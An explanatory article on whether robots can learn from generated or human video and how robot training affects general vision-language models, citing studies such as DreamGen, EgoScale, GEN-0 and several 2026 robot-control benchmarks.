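A video generator can produce scenes that nobody has filmed, including clips of a robot doing something new. In 2025, NVIDIA researchers used such clips to train a humanoid robot in a project called DreamGen. They adapted a generator to the robot, had it make videos of the robot performing new tasks, inferred the robot's actions from the videos, and trained the robot on the videos and inferred actions. The robot learned 22 new behaviours, although the recordings of people operating it by remote control covered only one kind of task, picking things up and putting them down.

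The actions have to be inferred from the generated frames, so errors can enter both when the video is generated and when the actions are inferred. A generator may show a cup rising although the fingers never closed around it, and the inferred actions would then teach the robot to lift without gripping. In Ye and colleagues' simulation, the method that generated a video of each task and then inferred the actions did little better than no initial training, and sometimes worse. They found that it often planned longer tasks incorrectly. Their generator dates from 2023. Newer ones make far better videos but still get a lot of everyday physics wrong, as the Physics-IQ results showed.

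### What is an hour of human video worth?

The closest thing to an estimate of how much robot data human video can replace comes from *Emergence of Human to Robot Transfer in Vision-Language-Action Models* (Kareer, Pertsch and colleagues, 2025), a paper from the robotics company Physical Intelligence. The researchers started with a model already trained on data from many robots. They had people wear cameras and record 14 hours of four tasks, each with something the robot data lacked, such as a new home or a rule for sorting eggs by colour. They then trained the model further, with and without these recordings.

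| Task | Robot data only | Robot data and human video |
|---|---|---|
| Tidy a spice rack in a new home | 32% | 71% |
| Tidy the top of a dresser in a new home | 25% | 50% |
| Clear a table that has new kinds of object on it | 53% | 63% |
| Sort eggs by colour | 57% | 78% |

For sorting eggs and tidying the dresser, human video was almost as good as a similar amount of data from the target robot. But for clearing the table, the model scored 25% with human video alone and 65% with data from the target robot. Data from a different robot also helped with this task, but less than data from the target robot, which suggests that part of the difficulty is adapting to any new body, human or not.

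The human recordings helped only because the model had already learned from a large and varied set of robot data. When its initial training included a quarter or less of that variety, it gained nothing from them. Kareer and colleagues found that greater variety also made the model's internal states for human and robot recordings more similar.

The human video had to teach the model just part of each task. The egg-sorting robot could already pick up an egg and put it in a carton, so it only had to learn from the video which carton to use. The researchers also didn't estimate how far each person's hand had closed, so the model learned when to open and close its gripper entirely from robot data.

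These results seem to conflict with EgoScale, where human video helped a model that had no earlier robot training. But EgoScale used over a thousand times as much human video, tracked every finger and tested a robot with humanlike hands. It also usually included many robot demonstrations of the task being tested, whereas Kareer and colleagues tested things that only the human recordings had shown. In EgoScale, training on 20,000 hours of loosely matched human video worked better on most tasks than training on 54 hours of carefully matched human and robot recordings, and combining the two worked better still. The value of an hour of human video relative to robot data therefore varies. The video helps more when the robot's body resembles ours and when the model has already learned how to move from robot data.

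Researchers are now working with far more data. *Learning Transferable World-Action Models from Task-Paired Human Videos* (2026) cites a paper, *Dyna-2*, that reports a scaling law over a million hours of data for models that predict both what will happen and what to do.

### Goldberg's 100,000-year gap

Ken Goldberg, a roboticist at the University of California, Berkeley, estimates in *Good Old Fashioned Engineering Can Close the 100,000 Year “Data Gap”* (2025) that a person would need about 100,000 years to read or view the text and images used to train a large vision-language model. The largest robot dataset reported at the time contained about one year of data. At that rate, he writes, collecting as much training data for a robot as ChatGPT had would take 100,000 years.

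A rough calculation gives a similar figure for text alone. If a model trains on 15 trillion tokens, each about three quarters of a word, and a person reads 250 words a minute without a break,

$$\frac{15\times10^{12}\times0.75}{250\times525{,}600}\approx 86{,}000\ \text{years}.$$

The arithmetic is correct, but the forecast depends on data collection never speeding up. If robots collected one year of data in the first year and doubled the amount every year after that, they would pass 100,000 years of data in the 17th year. A fleet of 100,000 robots working around the clock would collect that much in one year. Goldberg expects something like this to happen. He wants companies to combine AI with conventional engineering so that robots can do useful work now and collect data while they work. Ambi Robotics, which he co-founded, collected 22 years of data in four years from machines that sort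 packages.

Robots may also need much less than 100,000 years of their own data. They now usually start from a vision-language model, which has already learned from large amounts of text and images. Nobody knows how much more robot data they need, and a year of sorting packages may teach a robot less than a month of varied housework.

Goldberg considers using online video to close the gap, and estimates that YouTube holds 35,000 years of it. That is probably far too low, since people upload about 30,000 years of video every year. His main objection is that software can only roughly recover three-dimensional movements from flat video, and an error of less than a millimetre can make a robot drop a glass. EgoScale partly answers this, because its robot improved as the amount of video grew even though the hand tracking was noisy. But Zheng and colleagues corrected for the noise with more precise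 recordings and robot demonstrations, so they did not show that noisy video is enough by itself.

### Levine on substitutes for robot data

In his 2025 essay *Sporks of AGI*, Sergey Levine, a co-founder of Physical Intelligence, argues against relying on what he calls surrogate data, such as simulations, human video and recordings from hand-held grippers. He thinks such data are a compromise, like a spork, which is both a poor spoon and a poor fork. He is still optimistic about robots, with a median estimate of 2030 for when they will run households by themselves, according to the Dwarkesh Podcast's *Fully autonomous robots are much closer than you think*.

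Levine argues that a robot can learn a behaviour from surrogate data only if the behaviour works on the real robot, people can demonstrate it with the surrogate, and the model does not treat surrogate and real robot data as separate cases. More capable models are better at telling the two apart, so fewer behaviours should meet all three conditions as models improve. Developers can disguise the difference, for instance by drawing a robot arm over a person's arm, but this hides information that a capable model could use. He accepts surrogate data as a supplement to a broad base of real robot experience.

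Kareer and colleagues' paper, which Levine co-wrote a few months later, fits only part of this argument. Models with more varied training represented human and robot recordings more similarly and learned more from the human ones. This is evidence against the idea that better models increasingly keep the two apart. But human video helped only after extensive training on robots, which is consistent with Levine's view that it is a supplement.

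Commenters on Levine's essay raised other objections. One pointed out that tennis players develop most of their skill in drills and then adapt to real opponents, so the question is how much practice under real conditions a learner needs. Another thought that a robot with fingers has more in common with a person than with a robot that has a simple gripper. If so, human video might train a humanoid better than data from many existing robots would.

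### Brooks on touch

Rodney Brooks, who co-founded the company behind the Roomba vacuum cleaner, thinks video is the wrong kind of data. In *Why Today's Humanoids Won't Learn Dexterity* (2025), he criticizes Figure and Tesla for planning to train humanoid robots on videos of people at work. He argues that AI succeeded with speech, images and text partly because engineers had already developed good ways to record and transmit them, and that nothing comparable exists for touch.

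A human hand has about 17,000 sensors for light touch, roughly 1,000 of them in each fingertip. Brooks describes two videos from Roland Johansson's laboratory at Umeå University in Sweden. In one, a woman takes a match from a box and lights it in seven seconds. In the other, an anaesthetic has numbed her fingertips. She repeatedly fails to pick up a match, fumbles to turn it the right way round and takes four times as long.

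The match videos show that touch matters a lot when people use their hands, but not that a learner needs recordings of other people's touch. The woman could see and had a lifetime of practice, yet she still struggled with numb fingers, so more training video might not help a robot that can't feel what it touches. The robot may need sensors in its hands and its own practice using them. But the woman did eventually light the match, so sight and the remaining sensation in her hand were enough to do it slowly and clumsily.

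EgoScale shows that a robot can do more without touch than one might expect. Its model received camera images, an instruction and the positions of the robot's joints, and could often unscrew bottle caps or separate one card from a deck. Brooks anticipated this kind of evidence, saying that robot hands may perform a particular task well in a video but that the skill doesn't generalise. Zheng and colleagues tested a few tasks and trained on robot demonstrations of each, so they haven't shown that he is wrong about general dexterity.

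Some researchers have responded by also recording touch. *Ego2Real* (2026) teaches robots two-handed tasks from first-person demonstrations that combine video with touch data. This avoids having to control a robot remotely for every demonstration, but people must wear sensors to record the data, so the method loses the main advantage of internet video, which is that it already exists.

### Can watching be enough in principle?

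An experiment with kittens suggests that watching is not enough for animals. In 1963, Richard Held and Alan Hein raised pairs of kittens in the dark, except for a few hours a day in a striped, circular enclosure. In each pair, one kitten walked in a harness attached to a pivoting bar, and its movements carried the other around in a small gondola. Both saw much the same changing view, but only the walking kitten controlled it.

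The active kittens learned to stretch out their paws when lowered towards a table, and avoided what looked like a steep drop. The passive kittens did neither reliably. They had seen the world move but hadn't learned how that movement depended on their own, and a model trained on video without recorded actions is in the same position.

But after two days of moving freely in a lit room, the passive kittens behaved normally. This resembles V-JEPA 2's training, in which a small amount of robot data follows a large amount of video. It's unclear whether the kittens' earlier watching helped them recover quickly. Finding out would require comparing them with kittens kept in the dark until those two days.

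Andrew Lampinen and colleagues at Google DeepMind gave a more hopeful answer for machines in a 2023 paper, *Passive learning of active causal strategies in agents and language models*. They trained agents to imitate recordings of an expert that first experimented with a set of variables to learn which affected which, then used the results to reach a goal. The agents could not act during training, but when later allowed to, they ran their own experiments and discovered and used causal links that had never appeared in the recordings.

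So a learner that doesn't act during training can still learn how to find out what causes what. In the egg example, this would mean learning to test a few eggs with different grips before trusting the pattern in the videos. But Lampinen and colleagues' recordings included the expert's actions, and the expert experimented deliberately. Most internet video records no actions, and people rarely break eggs just to see how strong they are. The agents also had to act at test time to discover the new causal links, and a robot would have to do the same to learn anything the videos leave out, such as how hard it can squeeze.

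## Do models need robot training to understand space and act in it?

Training on robot data could make robots better at physical tasks. It could also make general-purpose models better at seeing and reasoning about space, even when they have no robot to control. There is now good evidence that it improves robots, but very little that it makes general models see better.

### How robots improve with more data

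The robotics company Generalist has run some of the largest experiments. *GEN-0 / Embodied Foundation Models That Scale with Physical Interaction* describes its model GEN-0, which trained on 270,000 hours (about 31 years) of recorded manual work in homes, warehouses and other workplaces. The largest robot dataset that Goldberg described contained one year. When Generalist announced a successor, GEN-1, in April 2026, it explained that the base models had trained on no robot data. People had worn cheap devices that recorded what they did, so these results are about physical experience in general, most of it human.

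Generalist trained versions of GEN-0 on different amounts of this data, then trained each further on the same 16 sets of tasks. It measured how well they predicted the next action, and found that the error followed a scaling law like the one for images and text, but with data in place of computation:

$$L(D)=\left(\frac{D_c}{D}\right)^{\alpha}$$

Here *D* is the amount of initial training data, and $D_c$ and α are numbers fitted to each set of tasks. The models with one billion parameters soon stopped improving, while those with six or seven billion continued to improve.

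More initial training also made real robots more successful, even with only 5.6 hours of recordings of the tasks themselves. The best results, up to 99%, came from combining all the initial data with more than 550 hours of task recordings. GEN-1 then reached 99% on three tasks with about one hour of robot data for each:

| Task | No initial training | GEN-0 | GEN-1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Service a robot vacuum cleaner | 2% | 50% | 99% |
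| Fold a box | 13% | 81% | 99% |
| Pack a phone | 42% | 62% | 99% |

The first two columns are the best evidence that physical data help, because they compare the same model with and without the initial training. GEN-1 had about twice as much data as GEN-0, but it also used better algorithms and learned from its own practice, so data alone may not explain its improvement. Generalist chose the tasks and says GEN-1 doesn't reach 99% on every task it has tried.

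Skills can also carry over from one robot to another. Google DeepMind (2025) reported that Apollo, a humanoid made by Apptronik, could do tasks that had been shown only to the two-armed ALOHA 2 robot. This makes robot data more useful, since developers can pool recordings from different machines.

### What 96% success in a car factory means

One of the most prominent factory trials used Google DeepMind's latest vision-language-action model, announced in November in *Gemini Robotics 2.5* (Parada, 2026). Apollo 2 humanoids on Mercedes-Benz production lines in Kecskemét, Hungary, and Sindelfingen, Germany, picked loose metal brackets out of bins and placed them in the right containers. They succeeded 96% of the time, according to Gasgoo's *Google Upgrades Robot “Brain,” Mercedes-Benz Plant Tests Achieve 96% Success Rate* (2026). Gemini Robotics ER tracked the overall job, and Gemini Robotics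 2.5 controlled the arms and hands.

宋 (2026), in *谷歌，上线最强机器人模型*, notes that the trial was a proof of concept and that Google did not disclose how many attempts the robots made, how long they worked or how fast the line ran. It is also unclear what counted as one success. If each bracket had a 96% chance of being placed correctly and errors were independent, all ten brackets in a set would be placed correctly only 66% of the time. Apptronik's chief executive said the model had a few weeks of extra training for the job and did only slightly worse on the real line than before the move.

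Google's laboratory tests covered a much wider range of tasks, and success rates varied more. 智东西's *谷歌端出最强机器人VLA！奔驰车间实测，干活成功率96%* (2026) reports that Gemini Robotics 2.5 closed the lid of a toolbox in 93% of attempts and swept rubbish into a dustpan in 52%. An earlier model had never managed either. With Gemini Robotics 2, released in July, a robot hand succeeded in 92% of attempts to unscrew a light bulb but only 36% of attempts to screw one in (Humanoid.guide's *Google DeepMind demonstrates Gemini Robotics 2 humanoid control*). Screwing a bulb in is probably harder because the robot first has to line up the threads.

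### Why learning to act can erase what a model knew

A vision-language-action model starts with the weights of a vision-language model, θ, which already support many abilities. Each step of robot training changes these weights to reduce the error in predicting actions:

$$\theta\leftarrow\theta-\eta\,\nabla L_{\text{robot}}$$

where η is the size of the step. For a small step, the error on an older ability, such as answering questions about pictures, changes by about

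$$\Delta L_{\text{old}}\approx-\eta\,\nabla L_{\text{old}}\cdot\nabla L_{\text{robot}} .$$

The step improves both abilities if the two gradients point in similar directions, but it makes the old ability worse if they point in opposing directions. Training doesn't correct this because the loss measures only the robot's actions. Robot recordings also tend to show the same few rooms and objects, so training on them does little to preserve what the model knows about everything else.

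In many designs, developers also attach a new module to produce smooth movements, and its weights start out random. Training passes the module's early errors back into the language model and changes it, even though those errors contain little useful information about the scene.

*ChatVLA*, a 2025 paper by Zhongyi Zhou and colleagues, describes how robot training can damage the link between what a model sees and what it says. The researchers first trained their model to control a robot, then gradually brought back pictures with text. They also gave control and understanding some separate parameters. The model scored 47.2% on MMStar, a general test of questions about pictures. The small Qwen model they started from scored about 48%, so they preserved its general ability but did not improve it.

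The simplest way to prevent forgetting is to mix data like the model's original training data into the robot training. The model then minimises $L_{\text{robot}}+\lambda L_{\text{old}}$, where λ sets how heavily training penalises losing the old abilities. Google did this in 2023 with RT-2, the first vision-language-action model, which learned from 130,000 robot demonstrations (Williams (2026), in *OpenAI’s Astra model is shockingly good at robotics*) alongside images and text from the web.

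Danny Driess and colleagues at Physical Intelligence went further in their 2025 paper *Knowledge Insulating Vision-Language-Action Models*. Their method has three parts:

1. The language model learns to predict robot movements as tokens, much as it predicts words. Its internal states therefore come to contain information that a robot needs.
2. A separate module reads those states and learns to produce smooth movements. A stop-gradient, the device that V-JEPA uses to fix its targets, prevents this module's errors from changing the language model.
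3. The language model continues to train on ordinary images and text as well.

Models trained in this way learned faster and followed instructions better than models without the shielding. Freezing the language model protected its knowledge completely, but robots then failed at their tasks. The original model's internal states apparently lacked information needed for control, or held it in a form that the new module couldn't use. This suggests that the small original vision-language model needed some training on actions to control a robot well. It doesn't show that the training improved the model's answers about pictures.

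### Does robot training improve spatial reasoning?

Google's embodied-reasoning models provide the closest thing to a measured gain. They answer questions, point to objects and plan a robot's work, while another model controls the detailed movements. Rasheed and colleagues compared Gemini Robotics-ER 2 with six general-purpose models on embodied understanding, using 400 questions about scenes a robot might face. They also tested the general-purpose models on finding objects in simulated homes.

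| Model | Embodied understanding | Simulated navigation |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 82.3% | 78% |
| Gemini Robotics-ER 2 | 78.5% | – |
| Qwen 3.8-Max | 77.8% | 70% |
| Muse Spark 1.3 | 76.5% | 67% |
| Claude Fable 5 | 70.0% | 64% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 68.0% | 60% |
| Kimi K3 | 65.2% | 48% |

Gemini Robotics-ER 2 scored 10.5 points higher than Gemini 3.1 Pro, a general model from the same company. Its specialised training may explain the gap, but the two models could differ in other ways. Specialised training also doesn't have to involve acting. Google's earlier embodied-reasoning models learned skills such as pointing, drawing 3D boxes around objects and matching points between views, all of which a model can learn from labelled images.

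Specialisation may also help mainly by making a model faster. Google's *Introducing Gemini Robotics ER 2* says the model was 91.3% accurate at finding key moments in video, such as when to stop pouring coffee. It was nearly as accurate as much larger models and ran four times as fast. A robot needs that speed, but speed isn't evidence that the model understands space in a way general models can't.

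A better experiment would continue training two copies of one model on the same robot videos, but give only one copy the recorded actions. If that copy then did better on unrelated visual questions, the actions would be the likely reason. Without this comparison, a gain after robot training could come from seeing more rooms and objects.

GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI has not presented as a robot model, scored 3.8 points higher than Gemini Robotics-ER 2, a robot specialist. That lead amounts to 15 questions, so chance could account for much of it. But two other general models, Qwen 3.8-Max and Muse Spark 1.3, came within about two points of Gemini Robotics-ER 2. General models can evidently do about as well as a robot specialist on this kind of question.

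In the navigation test, the models saw only the view from a simulated camera, with no map or target coordinates. They chose from a fixed set of moves and had to finish within a metre of the target object. In one episode, Astra ran into obstacles on its way to a pillow, backed up and went round them. None of the other five models found the pillow. The general models ranked in the same order on both tests, which suggests that navigation required many of the same abilities as answering the questions. But a fixed set of moves removes most of the difficulty of controlling a body, so the 78% is weak evidence of whether Astra could lift the pillow.

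### General models with arms and hands

Artificial Analysis' *Can language models drive a humanoid robot?* (2026) describes a more demanding test. Models wrote and ran code to control a simulated Unitree G1, a humanoid with 29 joints, two three-fingered hands and a camera in its head. For each of ten tasks, a model had five practice episodes and could keep only the notes and code it had written. It then attempted the task in ten new scenes with different rooms, lighting and layouts.

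GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in 61 of its 100 episodes, compared with 43 for Claude Fable 5.2 and 41 for GPT-6.2 Sol. Astra always succeeded at playing a melody on a toy piano, adding a number on an abacus and fitting a part onto a cart brought by a conveyor. Every model walked the robot to its goal each time. These four tasks account for 40 of Astra's successes. It succeeded in only 21 of the 60 episodes of the other tasks, which included carrying a box, pouring water and playing a chess move.

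Housework was much harder. Across all the models, only five dishes ended up in the dishwasher rack in 90 episodes, and no laundry stayed in the washing machine. A model can work out where a piano key is and send a finger there, but loading a dishwasher also requires a secure grip, a suitable angle and adjustments when the dish slips.

How well a model controls a robot depends heavily on how the two are connected. Anthropic's Frontier Red Team found that models mostly failed when they had to control the joints directly but did better when they supervised a controller that had already been trained to move the robot. The team concluded that language models couldn't yet control humanoids without such a controller. When a language model succeeds with one, the success is partly due to the training of that separate network.

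General models have also improved quickly at controlling real robot arms. On Ember-0, which tests a two-armed robot on 16 tasks with 30 trials each, the success rate rose from 19.6% with GPT-6 Astra to 41.2% with GPT-6.2 Astra about two months later, according to 量子位's *GPT-6.2 Astra再次暴击具身模型* (2026). The newer model could tie a knot in a rope and spread out a T-shirt, which no model had managed in 143 earlier attempts. In a separate test with a robot arm, GPT-6.2 Astra scored 79 and the cheaper GPT-6.2 Sol scored 78 (Artificial Analysis' *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (2026)).

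Dedicated robot models still have an advantage at complicated handling of objects. RoboColiseum, a simulated test described in 新智元's *全球顶级角斗场RoboColiseum爆冷！Opus 5.5竟击败GPT6、Gemini 4*, compared four leading general models with models built for robots. The general models were better at following instructions and understanding space, but all four did worse than a dedicated model called Paimon on tasks such as opening doors and pouring.

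In one failure in that test, a model recognised a cooking pot but held it awkwardly and failed to lift it. When the prompt told it to take hold of the handles, it lifted the pot with both hands. The model could already find the handles and had the motor skill to lift the pot, but it didn't use the handles until told to. Robot training would be one way to teach this, but a sentence in the prompt was enough in this case.

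Other failures depended on the information the model received as it worked. When the researchers stopped telling it how far each movement had missed its target, success at following instructions fell from 90% to 80%, and the average time rose from 32.5 to 58 minutes. Without a record of its earlier moves, a model could pick up a block but then kept repeating the same failed attempt to put it in a box. A language model can use feedback to correct itself, but the repeated rounds of reasoning are slow.

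Williams reports that GPT-6 Astra paused for seconds to plan each movement, which is too slow for most robot work. The model is also too large to run on the robot. On the hardest real-robot tasks in another benchmark, the best language model completed one in ten, and it took about 30 minutes and $115 per completed task (Playground, *The Robot Frontier Is Accelerating*, 2026). GEN-1 folds a box in about 12 seconds. The tasks were different, but the contrast shows why companies still train dedicated models for jobs that a robot has to repeat all day.

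### Did the general models train on robots anyway?

OpenAI and Anthropic haven't disclosed what their latest models trained on, so outsiders can't rule out a large amount of robot data. Playground, a company that evaluates robot models, believes training on robot data explains much of the recent progress. It compared 21 language models' coding scores with their ratings at controlling robots. Since these models control robots by writing code, the two should rise together, and they mostly did, with a rank correlation of 0.81.

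GPT-6.2 Astra's robot rating was 382 points higher than its coding scores predicted, and Claude Fable 5.2's was 190 points higher. On Playground's scale, every 400 points multiplies a model's odds of outscoring a rival by ten, so these gaps multiply the odds by roughly nine and three. Adjusting for a broad measure of intelligence barely reduced the gaps. Google's Gemini 4 Carbon improved greatly at coding over its predecessor but gained only 70 points at controlling robots.

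This pattern is consistent with OpenAI and Anthropic having trained their newest models for robot use, but Playground acknowledges that its results can't identify the cause. Training on 3D design or computer use could also have helped, since it teaches a model how actions change a scene without requiring a physical body. Williams says interest in using GPT-6 Astra for robotics began with OpenAI's demonstrations of the model building detailed objects in design software.

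The results so far are fairly strong evidence that a model doesn't need extensive robot training to answer questions about space. Models from three companies did about as well as Google's specialist model, and robot training could explain this only if all three companies had used a lot of undisclosed robot data. The results are weaker evidence that a model can handle objects without such training, because the general models still do worst at tasks where contact matters, and the best of them are the most likely to have had robot training.

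A model trained without robot data may still need some physical experience before it can act well. Artificial Analysis gave every model five practice episodes per task, and each model wrote down what it had learned about the robot. This practice is far shorter than the thousands of hours in a robot dataset and doesn't change the model's weights, but it still teaches the model what happens when it moves.
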